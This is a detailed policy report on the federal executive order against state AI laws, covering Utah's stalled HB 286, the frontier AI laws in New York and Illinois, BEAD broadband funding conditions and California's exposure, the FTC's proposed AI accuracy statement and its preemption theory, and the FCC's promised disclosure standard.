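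House Speaker Mike Schultz sided with the administration. He told reporters he could understand its worries about a state law "telling the federal government around what to do on national security". The bill's text gives little support to that reading. Its duties fell on private developers, and its definition of catastrophic risk excluded lawful activity by the federal government. A better argument would have been that weapons and large cyberattacks are matters for federal agencies, and that a small state office should not be collecting reports about them. Cabrera also reported a concern among Utah's Republican leaders that state rules on AI development could drive companies to countries with laxer laws.

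Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, doubted that national security was the real motive. According to KUER, he told NPR that David Sacks had pushed harder than anyone to loosen controls on selling Nvidia's chips to China. ParentsRISE!, an online safety campaign group, asked the governor and legislative leaders to revive the bill, which it called "the bare minimum". It complained that officials in Washington had raised no specific objection that anyone could answer.

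The House never held a final vote on the bill. PRIA's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), shows that the House "circled" the bill on February 5, setting it aside without a decision, and sent it back to the Rules Committee on March 3. On March 6 the House struck the bill's enacting clause, the words that would have given it legal force. BillTrack50 (2026), another tracking service, lists the bill in the House file for bills not passed.

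Some accounts say HB 286 was defeated in the Senate, probably through confusion with Fiefia's other AI bill, HB 438, which covered chatbots that simulate friendship or romance. Cabrera reported that HB 438 would have required hourly reminders to minors that they were not talking to a human and banned content that encouraged them to harm themselves. Schultz supported it while holding back HB 286. HB 438 passed the House 68 to 1, but the Senate rejected it 15 to 12 on March 5, according to PRIA's *Utah H.B. 438* (2026). The White House memo did not mention HB 438.

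The memo cannot have caused the hold on the bill, because Casey Snider, the House majority leader, moved to circle the bill a week before the date on the memo. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) wrongly said that the White House sent the memo days before his motion. The private conversations might have caused the hold, since they seem to have begun a few days before it. The memo probably made it harder to bring the bill back. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had "created enough confusion and conflicting opinions to doom it".

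Sacks had said at the signing that the administration was not pushing back on state child safety measures, and Fortune reported that the White House had said it would not target laws that protect consumers and children. HB 286 also tested that promise, because it combined child protection with rules on catastrophic risk. The White House could have asked Fiefia to keep the child protection provisions and drop the catastrophic risk rules, but according to Axios' source, it proposed no changes.

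### Florida, Ohio and the letter from 50 Republicans

In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned by the work of officials seeking to pressure lawmakers" in Utah and elsewhere to abandon bills on the risks of leading AI laboratories. They said state action was "fully consistent with conservative principles" and with his aim of faster innovation. Mintz (2026), a law firm, linked the letter to the Utah memo. The White House did not directly answer Axios' questions about the letter.

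In Florida, Governor Ron DeSantis backed a bill called the AI Bill of Rights, which passed the state Senate that same week. House Speaker Daniel Perez said he would not bring it up for a vote and that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws. Florida is weaker evidence of deterrence than Utah, because Perez may have been avoiding a fight with Washington or may have agreed with the president. If he agreed, the order gave him an argument for something he already wanted to do.

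The Ohio bill differed in that it would impose no obvious compliance cost on developers. Representative Thad Claggett, who signed the letter, wanted to bar AI systems from any form of legal personhood. He was rewriting the bill in March. Although he had publicly protested against federal pressure, he told Axios that he would ask the White House for its views at some point, but only once the bill was ready.

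By late April, Axios was describing White House calls to state legislators as a "whack-a-mole approach" in place of a national policy. It also reported that officials were intervening in Republican-led states to change bills they disliked, so they were not trying to block every bill. The White House could have applied much of this pressure without an executive order, but the order gave its calls more weight because it told federal officials to seek lawsuits and financial penalties against states that ignored them.

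### What states did anyway

The day Trump signed the order, The Markup reported that it had alarmed officials in California, which had enacted more AI rules since 2016 than any other state. Eight days later, on December 19, 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers. The order did not frighten Hochul, a Democrat, into a veto. But legislators had passed the bill in June, so its enactment does not show whether the order discouraged them from starting new bills.

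The main duties under New York's RAISE Act begin on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California usually allows. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois is better evidence of what legislators were willing to do under the order. Its SB 315 became law in July 2026, five months after the Utah memo and while Congress was still debating a federal standard. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) explains that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits are in addition to a requirement, which California also has, that companies publish a safety framework and follow it.

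*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and describes all three as based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Utah's HB 286, which the White House called unfixable, had the same basic design. The three other laws took effect, or were about to, in states governed by Democrats.

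Legislators elsewhere introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to a count by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, in The News International's *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning* (2026). In December, Jones (2026) reported in *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* that the annual review by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, found interest in AI regulation in both parties. The association has a stake in showing that state rules are multiplying, because this helps the case for a single federal law, but its conclusion about their growth is similar to the Forum's.

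A rise in the number of AI bills introduced shows that the order did not scare legislators away from the subject. It is weak evidence about the laws that resulted, since most AI bills fail in any year. Sponsors also risk almost nothing by introducing a bill, because the order's penalties would apply only after it became law.

### Deterrence or narrower bills

There is good evidence that state bills became narrower, but less evidence that the order was the reason. Six months after the signing, Levy (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that legislators had retreated from wide-ranging bills, including ones that would have held developers responsible for biased systems, to narrower measures on how chatbots treat children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe. Levy attributed the change to governors, who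 had vetoed or otherwise derailed the broader bills because they thought them too hard on the industry. Some of that resistance came before the order. Colorado Governor Jared Polis, for example, had asked legislators to revise or delay the state's AI act well before December 2025.

Colorado eventually replaced the act with a narrower law, SB 26-189, after xAI and the Justice Department had challenged the original in court. When the administration criticised the old law by name in a new federal proposal in July, Colorado had already repealed it (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). Federal pressure probably contributed to the change, but it came through a lawsuit rather than the Commerce list, and the governor already favoured moving in that direction.

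The administration said it aimed to stop states from regulating ahead of Congress. NPR's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) noted that Trump and his officials had repeatedly criticised the patchwork of state laws. On that view, even a modest disclosure law that costs little to follow is a problem, because it adds to the patchwork. This would explain why the White House refused to negotiate over HB 286. It also means that legislators could not make a bill safe just by narrowing it.

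State officials who opposed the order replied that Congress had passed nothing to replace their laws and that children were already being harmed. They could also point out that the new frontier laws were similar. A company that had written a safety framework for California would have done much of the work needed to comply with New York's law, although the different reporting deadlines and the Illinois audits would still add to its costs.

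The pressure worked best where Republicans controlled the legislature. Leaders in Utah and Florida had political reasons to avoid a quarrel with Trump, who could appeal to them as allies. Democratic leaders in New York and Illinois had no such reasons, and opposing him may even have helped them with their voters. The order therefore seems to have held back AI laws mainly in Republican-led states, although the laws that most worried its supporters came from Democratic-led ones. Its full effect on Republican legislators is hard to measure, because some may have decided not to introduce a bill after seeing what happened to Fiefia's.

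## Broadband money and other federal grants as leverage

BEAD, the federal broadband program, is the only grant program the order names. At the end of September 2026, states were still waiting to learn how they could use the approximately $21 billion left in it. The Commerce Department had not issued the notice that would deny some of that money to states with onerous AI laws. Each state could lose only part of its allocation. California could lose about $0.4 billion of its $1.86 billion.

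### How BEAD divides its money

Congress created BEAD in the 2021 infrastructure law and authorized $42.45 billion for it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within Commerce, runs the program under its administrator, Arielle Roth.

The U.S. Code's *Grants for broadband deployment* sets the formula for dividing the money among states. NTIA divides a tenth of it in proportion to the number of unserved homes and businesses each state has in areas where networks cost more to build. A location is unserved if it lacks reliable service of at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. Every state also gets at least $100 million, and NTIA divides nearly all the rest in proportion to each state's share of the country's unserved locations. A state's allocation therefore depends on the gaps in its coverage, not on its other policies.

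NTIA releases at least 20 percent of a state's allocation when it approves the state's initial proposal, and the rest when it approves the final one. The state then awards competitive grants to internet providers. Besides building networks, the state may spend the money on mapping, Wi-Fi in apartment buildings, programs that help people get online, and anything else NTIA finds necessary to the program's goals. Under the original rules, states could also spend leftover funds on job training, telehealth and cybersecurity, according to StateScoop.

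### Why half the money is left

In June 2025 the administration rewrote the program's rules through NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025), which promised taxpayers the "Benefit of the Bargain". The new rules favored the cheapest way of connecting each place instead of fiber optic cable, which the old rules had preferred. According to a passage quoted by the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2025), NTIA also withdrew its approval of every non-deployment activity that states had planned and told them to describe only building projects in their final proposals.

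NTIA finished approving the states' plans in August 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round* (2026) reports that a spokesperson then confirmed the agency expected $21 billion to remain, which is 49 percent of the program's budget. Roth credits the new rules for the surplus. Democrats on the House committee that oversees NTIA also attribute it to the new rules, but say the administration imposed "cheap, ephemeral, and less reliable" technology on states that had planned for something better.

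The two sides disagree about whose money it is. Roth has called it savings. Rep. McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, answered in a June 2026 letter that the funds are "state allocations" and not a federal reserve (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026). The statute supports her. If a state fails to use its full allocation by the deadline, NTIA "shall reallocate" the unused amount to other states with approved final proposals, so money that California forfeited would not return to the Treasury.

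### What section 5 asks of a state

Section 5(a) of the Trump administration's *Executive Order 14365* (2025) excludes states with onerous AI laws from the non-deployment funds and tells Commerce to set conditions for all the remaining BEAD money. It does not say how an excluded state could become eligible again, but Commerce could add a way, for example by promising to restore the money if the state repeals its law.

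Under section 5(b), by contrast, a state could keep its law and still receive a discretionary grant if it agreed not to enforce the law for the length of the grant. A company that ignored the law during that period might still face penalties later, depending on the agreement's wording.

### The missing notice

NTIA has repeatedly put off its guidance on the leftover money. The guidance was due in March 2026, as was the order's notice. On April 22 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators that the agency would finish "over the next two months", according to *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD ‘Non Deployment Funds’* (2026) by ILSR, a group that supports locally owned internet networks. On June 30 Roth told a House subcommittee to expect the guidance "this summer". She said she had made "no final decision" on the AI notice and that it would comply with the law, Roll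 Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026) reported.

On September 3, NTIA published a BEAD policy notice that opened a new round of building projects and left other uses to "subsequent guidance". This was not the notice the order requires. Broadband Breakfast noted that the later guidance would still have to specify which states could not have the money because of their AI laws. The next day NTIA said that more guidance was not coming right away, according to *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026). States were still waiting on September 30, when *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported another appeal from the Senate. It is unclear whether NTIA issued the AI notice after that.

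No state had lost money under section 5(a) by then. But the wait for guidance affected every state, including those with no AI laws, which made the policy awkward for Republicans. Six of the 14 senators who asked NTIA in December 2025 to preserve states' access to the funds were Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Want to Keep Non-Deployment Funds* (2025). One of them, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, wants to spend some of the money on internet-connected farm equipment. Richard Hudson of North Carolina, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee, supports using some for emergency call systems.

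The September round also reduces the non-deployment money that the order can put at risk. States with onerous AI laws can take part because the round pays for building networks. Each state will have a spending cap, which NTIA will work out from how many locations become eligible and what the state's approved plan pays, on average, to connect one. Nobody will know exactly how much non-deployment money is left until the process ends, which could take nine months, into June 2027.

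### California's exposure in dollars

California has several of the AI laws that commentators expected Commerce to list. The figures below come from the California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution T-17920* (2026), a draft that the state's broadband staff prepared in July. The exceptions are the remainder and the last two rows, which are calculated from the draft's numbers and the statute's limit on administrative costs.

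| Part of California's BEAD allocation | Amount |
|---|---|
| Whole allocation | about $1,860 million |
| Proposed awards for building networks | $1,415 million |
| Remainder | about $445 million |
| Most that the state may spend on administration (2 percent) | about $37 million |
| Left for other uses | about $408 million |

The order therefore threatens between a fifth and a quarter of California's allocation. Nationally, about half of the BEAD money is left over, so California has proportionally less to lose than the average state.

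NTIA's review increased the amount at risk. California's first version of its final proposal, from December 2025, would have spent $1,576 million on networks. Over eight rounds of questions, NTIA got the state to cut this by $161 million, mainly by removing locations from the program, which raised the remainder from about $284 million to about $445 million. The new building round could reverse some of that increase. If NTIA accepted 10,000 more locations in California, at the plan's average cost of $5,254 each, about $53 million would no longer be at risk under the order.

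The other $1.4 billion came with a different condition, on broadband laws rather than AI. NTIA added "Condition 50" to its grant terms in November 2025. It bars a state that takes the money from enforcing its own broadband rules against any provider that receives BEAD funds. The restriction lasts 14 years and covers laws the state has not yet passed, according to *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026). California would have to stop enforcing its net neutrality law, which makes providers treat all websites and apps equally, and its rules on affordable service. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, estimated that this could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040.

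California was the last state to accept its BEAD grant. It accepted on November 3, 2026, but disputed the condition and said it would stand by its net neutrality law (Johnson 2026, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*). In a letter to Commerce, the state called the terms vague and denied that they overrode state law. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan 2026) reported two days later that the administration gave these concerns little weight. The episode shows that NTIA is willing to use grant terms against state laws. It also shows that a state might respond to an AI condition by taking the money and arguing later about what it had agreed to.

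### What the broadband statute allows

The order cites the BEAD statute's two provisions on approving proposals and using funds. Before NTIA approves a proposal, it must determine whether "the use of funds proposed" fits the list of permitted uses, is in the public interest and serves the purposes of the law. Commerce's best argument is probably that paying a state with harmful AI rules is not in the public interest, but the test applies to the use of the money. For example, an internet class for retired people is just as useful in a state that regulates hiring software.

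The states can point out that NTIA "shall make available" the remainder of an allocation once it approves the final proposal, and that it has now approved them all. But those proposals covered only construction, as NTIA had instructed, so the agency has not yet reviewed any plans for the remaining money. It can reasonably ask to see how a state would spend the money before releasing it, but that is a much smaller power than excluding the state altogether. The statute also lets NTIA take back a grant for poor performance, waste, fraud or breaking the rules on choosing providers, but it does not mention AI laws.

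Discussing state rules on broadband prices in ILSR's *Withholding BEAD Funds Because of State Affordability Laws On Shaky Legal Ground*, Stephanie Weiner, a former chief counsel at NTIA, said that the agency has "considerable discretion" over grant terms but needs legal authority for each one. Her point applies more strongly to AI laws, which are further from the program's subject. A Lawfare analysis concluded that the states have the better reading of the statute. Even if a court found the text ambiguous, it would probably apply the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic and political significance.

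In a March letter to Roth, the House Energy and Commerce Democrats (2026) also argued that withholding the money over AI laws would be an impoundment, meaning a refusal by the executive to spend what Congress has appropriated. That argument would be strong if NTIA kept the funds, but weaker if it gave them to other states. Even then, NTIA would need authority to exclude the state that lost the money.

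A state with a good argument could still find it hard to win in court. Congress exempted BEAD decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which states usually use to challenge federal agencies. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., can review these decisions, and it must uphold NTIA unless it finds corruption, fraud, bias or similar misconduct. These grounds resemble those for overturning a private arbitrator's award, and an ordinary misreading of the statute might not be enough. Constitutional claims have a better chance, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must clearly state any intent to keep such claims out of court.

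### The Supreme Court's limits on conditional grants

The Constitution gives Congress the power to spend, as Just Security argued when the administration first proposed weighing states' AI rules in funding decisions in its 2025 AI Action Plan. Congress can attach conditions to the money it offers states, including ones it could not impose directly. The Supreme Court has limited this power in three well-known cases. In each, the disputed condition came from a statute, whereas the AI condition comes from the president. Before the limits below became relevant, Commerce would have to show that Congress had delegated the power to add the condition.

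*Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1981) concerned a federal grant law that listed rights for people with developmental disabilities. The Court held that the list did not bind states that took the money. It compared such grants to contracts and said Congress must state a condition unambiguously so that states know what they are accepting. The BEAD statute contains no condition about AI. Commerce could reply that its notice would tell states the terms before they received any non-deployment funds. Courts let agencies fill in the details of a condition, but here Commerce would supply the condition itself. "Onerous" is also a poor contract term, because a state could not tell in advance which laws would cost it money.

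In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Conditions on federal funds must relate to the federal interest in the program, and the Court thought this one did because young people were driving across state lines to drink. Sean Conway, a former NTIA general counsel, expected this requirement to raise the most interesting question about the AI notice. He told Broadband Breakfast in December 2025 that much would depend on how NTIA explained the connection to BEAD's purposes.

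The order directs Commerce to argue that fragmented AI rules threaten broadband projects, and Roth told the House subcommittee that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship". The most plausible version of the argument is that people subscribe to fast internet for what they can do with it. If conflicting state rules kept useful AI products off the market, fewer rural households would subscribe, and the networks that serve them would earn less.

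Representative Doris Matsui of California replied to Roth that Congress funded broadband to connect people and "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI". The administration's reasoning would also let NTIA punish a state for its privacy or consumer protection laws, since video, banking and online shopping all increase demand for broadband. If AI laws endangered new networks, the obvious response would be to stop paying for networks in those states. The order instead leaves that money alone and withholds funds that could help people afford devices and learn to use the internet, which would itself reduce demand. Courts have rarely struck down a condition under the loose relatedness test in *Dole*, but the connection between AI laws and broadband is much weaker than the one between drinking and road safety.

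The states' weakest constitutional argument is coercion. In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid funds for refusing to expand the program. Medicaid money made up more than 10 percent of a typical state's budget, and Chief Justice John Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head". The highway money at stake in *Dole* was less than 0.5 percent of South Dakota's budget. California's one-time $408 million is less than 0.2 percent of its annual budget of more than $300 billion. A small rural state with a large BEAD surplus would have a better case, but would probably still lose.

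Broadband Breakfast's *Uncertain Reactions to the Executive Order on AI and BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2025) reported that experts saw these problems the day after Trump signed the order, but that states were not certain to sue. Lawfare later described state attorneys general as preparing a challenge. The missing notice makes a lawsuit difficult for now, because a state that has not lost money, or even seen the terms, would struggle to show a court that the condition harmed it.

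### Discretionary grants

Section 5(b) could affect far more money than section 5(a) because it applies to discretionary grants across the government. It is also harder to track, since the order does not require agencies to publish the results of their reviews. It is unclear whether any agency has imposed an AI condition under section 5(b), or whether any state has signed an agreement not to enforce a law.

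Whether an agency could legally condition grants on a state's AI laws would depend on the program. An agency that funds AI research might plausibly argue that those laws affect the work it is paying for, but one that funds rural clinics would have trouble finding a connection. The requirements of clear notice and relatedness still apply, and an agency's freedom to choose among applicants does not by itself entitle it to demand changes in a state's unrelated laws. If several agencies imposed the condition at once, a state could make a stronger coercion argument than it could over BEAD alone.

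The agreements would also raise a practical problem, because the grant applicant is often a state university or a health department, which ordinarily has no authority to promise that the attorney general will stop enforcing a statute. The governor might not have that authority either. A state that refused to sign would usually be in a better position to sue than one excluded from BEAD, because most grant programs, unlike BEAD, are not exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act.

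## Attempts to replace state laws through the FTC, the FCC and Congress

The order's plan to replace state AI laws with federal rules had not displaced any state law by early December 2026. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had proposed a policy statement, almost four months late. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had promised a proceeding on a disclosure standard, but it is unclear whether he opened one. The White House had sent Congress its recommendations in March, but Congress had not enacted them.

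### The federal proposal that named Colorado's law

In July 2026 the news service Stateline reported, in a story carried by News From The States, that the Trump administration had made a new proposal through the FTC against state AI laws it considered ideologically biased, and that the proposal mentioned Colorado's law. The FTC enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce.

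The FTC released its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) on July 1. It appeared in the Federal Register on July 7 as a notice with no effective date, and the public had until July 31 to comment. According to the FTC, the commission voted 2–0 to publish it. No Democrat sat on the commission at the time. The chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the comments would help the agency write a final policy, but the FTC does not seem to have issued one by early December.

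The order told the FTC to issue the statement by March 11. That month TechFreedom (2026) urged the agency to take public comments first, arguing that a conflict between state and federal law raises hard questions about federalism, free speech and the FTC's own doctrine. Agencies don't usually ask for comments on a policy statement, and the law firm BCLP called the step "curious" in *Ctrl + Alt + Deceive?* (2026).

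By July the FTC faced a different Colorado law, because the legislature had replaced Senate Bill 24-205 with SB 26-189 in May. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) describes the new law as a lighter framework focused on disclosure. The FTC objected to it as well, because an AI company might still be liable when a customer used its product in a discriminatory way. The opening paragraph of the agency's statement, reprinted in Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gives "Colorado's recently revised Artificial Intelligence Act" as an example of a law that might lead a company to steer its system's answers.

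### How a state law could require deception

The FTC argues that AI companies tell customers, both "explicitly and implicitly", that their systems try to give accurate output that serves the user's stated goals, and that customers reasonably rely on this. In its view, a company that secretly trains its system to pursue some other goal misleads them, which Section 5 forbids if the matter is important enough to affect their choices.

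The FTC adds that a company cannot defend itself by pointing to state law. If a state required the secret steering, the company would have to break one law to obey the other. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC as writing that a state law plainly clashes with the purpose of Section 5 if it makes an AI company mislead its customers.

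Suppose a bank buys a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan, and the model gives one ethnic group lower scores on average. The developer fears liability in Colorado if the bank relies on those scores, so it adjusts them to narrow the gap and does not tell the bank. The bank believes it has bought the best available prediction. On the FTC's theory, the developer has deceived the bank, even if Colorado ordered the adjustment. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* similarly describes the agency's worry that a company might suppress a correct result to avoid a disparate outcome.

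The theory applies to deliberate design choices, not ordinary mistakes. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC accepts that hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, do not violate Section 5 by themselves. However, a company may not mislead people about how often they happen.

It is uncontroversial that Section 5 applies to AI products. Sayyed (2026) agreed in comments to the agency, and pointed to recent FTC cases against companies such as DoNotPay and Evolv Technologies over claims about how well their AI worked. If the developer in the example had told the bank in writing that it never adjusted its scores, the bank would have an ordinary deception complaint. The dispute is over companies that made no such statement.

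For those companies, the FTC has to rely on an implied one. Kevin Moriarty, a privacy lawyer who advised the FTC's previous chair, Lina Khan, pointed out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty 2026) that the commission once rejected a similar idea. In a case against the tractor maker International Harvester, FTC staff argued that selling a machine implied it was reasonably safe, so silence about a danger was deceptive. The commissioners refused to treat "pure omissions" as deception because they saw no limit to how far that idea would extend. The FTC can answer that AI companies are not silent, since they constantly advertise how capable and useful their systems are. But advertising a chatbot as useful is very different from promising that nobody has adjusted its answers.

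### What counts as a truthful output

The order uses the phrase "truthful outputs", while the FTC mostly refers to accuracy. Arnold & Porter expected companies to object that the agency had not clearly defined "accuracy", "truthfulness", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives". These terms are harder to apply to the systems that Colorado regulates, which mostly score or rank people, than to a chatbot's answer about the date of a battle.

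A prediction about one applicant is not true or false when the model makes it. Accuracy is measured by comparing many predictions with an outcome, so it depends on which outcome the developer chose. For example, a hiring model might be trained on managers' ratings of past employees. If the managers underrated women, a model that reproduced their ratings perfectly would still be wrong about who did the best work. Correcting its scores would make it more accurate about performance but less accurate about ratings.

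This supports the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income consumers, against the FTC. The center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says that the agency falsely assumes any attempt to reduce bias makes a system less accurate, and that this assumption contradicts more than a decade of research.

The FTC's worry has some basis, though, because equalizing approval rates between groups can reduce accuracy. Suppose that 10 percent of loan applicants in one group would default and 20 percent in another, and that a model could identify every one of them. A bank that followed the model would approve 90 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second. To approve equal shares, the bank would have to reject some people who would repay or accept some who would default. Whether a state law requires equal approval rates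 is a separate question.

General-purpose chatbots raise a further problem because developers shape nearly everything about how they answer. Developers train a model to be polite, refuse some dangerous requests and avoid defaming people, and each of these can override what a user asked for. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means for them. Officials have no earlier, unsteered version of the product to measure the distortion against. The agency could plausibly reply that users expect politeness and refusals but not a political slant, though officials would then have to decide which of a company's choices are political.

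Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object to this on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They argue that the government "may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". Moriarty's reading is less alarming. He notes that the legal analysis covers companies' claims about their models, not the models' answers to users, so a company could build a chatbot with a progressive slant if it was open about it. The difference matters because the First Amendment leaves the government much more power to punish misleading advertising than opinions. It would matter less in practice if the FTC treated every company as having implicitly promised a neutral chatbot, because investigators would then have to read the chatbot's answers to check whether the company had kept that promise.

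### Why a disclosure removes most of the conflict

The FTC accepts that a company can avoid deceiving people by disclosing what its model is designed to do. The notice has to be prominent enough to change what customers expect, so a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough. In the loan example, the developer could state on the report itself that it had adjusted the scores to comply with antidiscrimination law. It would then comply with both Colorado's law and Section 5, because the bank would know what it was buying.

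This seriously weakens the preemption argument. The FTC Act does not expressly override state law, so the agency has to show an implied conflict. The simplest kind exists when a company cannot obey both laws, but here a company can obey both by making the adjustment and disclosing it. A state law would prevent that only if it required the adjustment and also banned the company from mentioning it. Colorado's laws have instead moved toward more disclosure.

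The remaining argument is that state law is an obstacle to what Congress wanted. Arnold & Porter sketched the best version, which is that a law like Colorado's makes deception more likely by pressuring developers to change outputs in ways they would find hard to disclose fully. But on that reasoning, almost any state rule that affects a product could conflict with Section 5, because a business might always hide how it had complied. Moriarty adds that later decisions have narrowed *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline*, the 1988 Supreme Court case that the FTC cites, and that Ferguson himself called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

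The FTC wrote cautiously that federal law implicitly displaces a state's law "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". That is true of any state law, and it leaves open whether Colorado's conflicts with such a scheme. The agency was bolder in its press release, where it said that Colorado's act "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" and applied the sentence about preemption to "such a law". Ferguson complied with the order's instruction, but gave states and companies very little they could use to decide whether a particular law is still valid.

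### What a policy statement can do

A policy statement explains how an agency intends to use its powers. It is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, as BCLP notes, and Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* also distinguishes it from a rule. Even in final form, it cannot preempt a state law. A court that held that federal law displaced Colorado's act would have to rely on Section 5 itself. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the FTC's opinion would count only as far as it persuaded them.

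The statement could still influence companies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, told the FTC that the statement discourages businesses from following state law by threatening to sue those that do. EPIC (2026) argued that complying with a consumer protection law is not deceptive, and that a company that ignored one would be more likely to break Section 5. A business that sells in Colorado could face an FTC investigation if it adjusted its outputs and a state lawsuit if it did not.

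For most companies, the cheapest response would be to keep obeying the state law and add a notice. Arnold & Porter thought it unclear whether a general notice would be enough, such as one saying that a system's outputs comply with antidiscrimination law. Businesses that adapt another company's model for their own customers would find it harder to write a notice, because they may not know how the original developer steered the model.

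The theory could also add to federal regulation of AI, although the order's purpose was to reduce it. If offering a chatbot implies a promise of neutrality, it may imply other promises. Moriarty suggests that users might reasonably expect a chatbot to recommend products in their interest and not an advertiser's, or to have been trained only on lawfully obtained data. A later commission could bring cases on any of these grounds. He also finds the proposal hard to reconcile with Ferguson's earlier position. When the FTC referred a complaint about Snapchat's chatbot to the Justice Department, Ferguson dissented, saying that applying Section 5 in that case conflicted with the First Amendment. The complaint is not public, so Ferguson may have had reasons that would not apply here.

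### The FCC's promised disclosure standard

The FTC route targets laws that affect a model's answers and does little about disclosure laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. For those, the order relies on the FCC, whose chairman had to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard. The order does not specify what developers would have to disclose. If the FCC had the power to adopt a standard, it could require less disclosure than California does and override the state's additional requirements.

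The day after Trump signed the order, FCC chairman Brendan Carr announced that the agency would start such a proceeding (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). Asked later whether agencies like his had authority to preempt state AI laws, Carr did not claim that they did. "We're open-minded on where that goes," he said, according to FedScoop. He did not have to wait for Commerce's overdue list to open the proceeding, but it is unclear whether he did so in 2026.

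Some accounts confuse this proceeding with an older one. On September 30, 2025, more than two months before the order, the FCC opened an inquiry into barriers to building wired networks. In one paragraph, the FCC asked whether state or local laws on AI were "effectively prohibiting" companies from providing wireline telecommunications. An inquiry only gathers information, and this one concerned phone and internet companies that use AI, not developers that train it. The FCC was also unsure whether it could preempt state AI rules. It asked commenters to "provide legal theories on how the Commission has authority" to do so and to give examples of rules that caused trouble, according to the law blog Regulatory Oversight.

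The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia answered that inquiry in *Reply Comments* (2025) on December 17, six days after Trump signed the order. Most of them were Democrats, but Republican-led Tennessee and Utah joined. Most of their legal argument also applies to the disclosure standard, although they were not responding to it.

The FCC had relied on Section 253 of the Communications Act, which stops states from prohibiting anyone from offering a "telecommunications service". The act defines telecommunications as sending information that the user has chosen, "without change in the form or content". A phone call is the classic example. A service that generates, stores or processes information is an "information service". The attorneys general argued that a chatbot is plainly an information service because it composes a reply rather than merely carrying the user's words.

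This classification matters because the FCC has little power over information services. The letter cites a 2019 decision, *Mozilla v. FCC*, in which a federal appeals court held that the commission cannot preempt state law in an area it has no authority to regulate. The FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules, on the theory that broadband was an information service, and had tried to stop states from passing replacements. The court upheld the repeal but blocked the ban on state replacements. To override California's AI law, Carr would have to find authority over AI companies that Congress has never clearly given the FCC.

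The attorneys general also argued that Section 253 applies only when a state law actually prevents, or nearly prevents, a company from providing service. They wrote that AI systems use telecommunications and are unlikely to stop anyone from building a network. They relied on the major questions doctrine as well.

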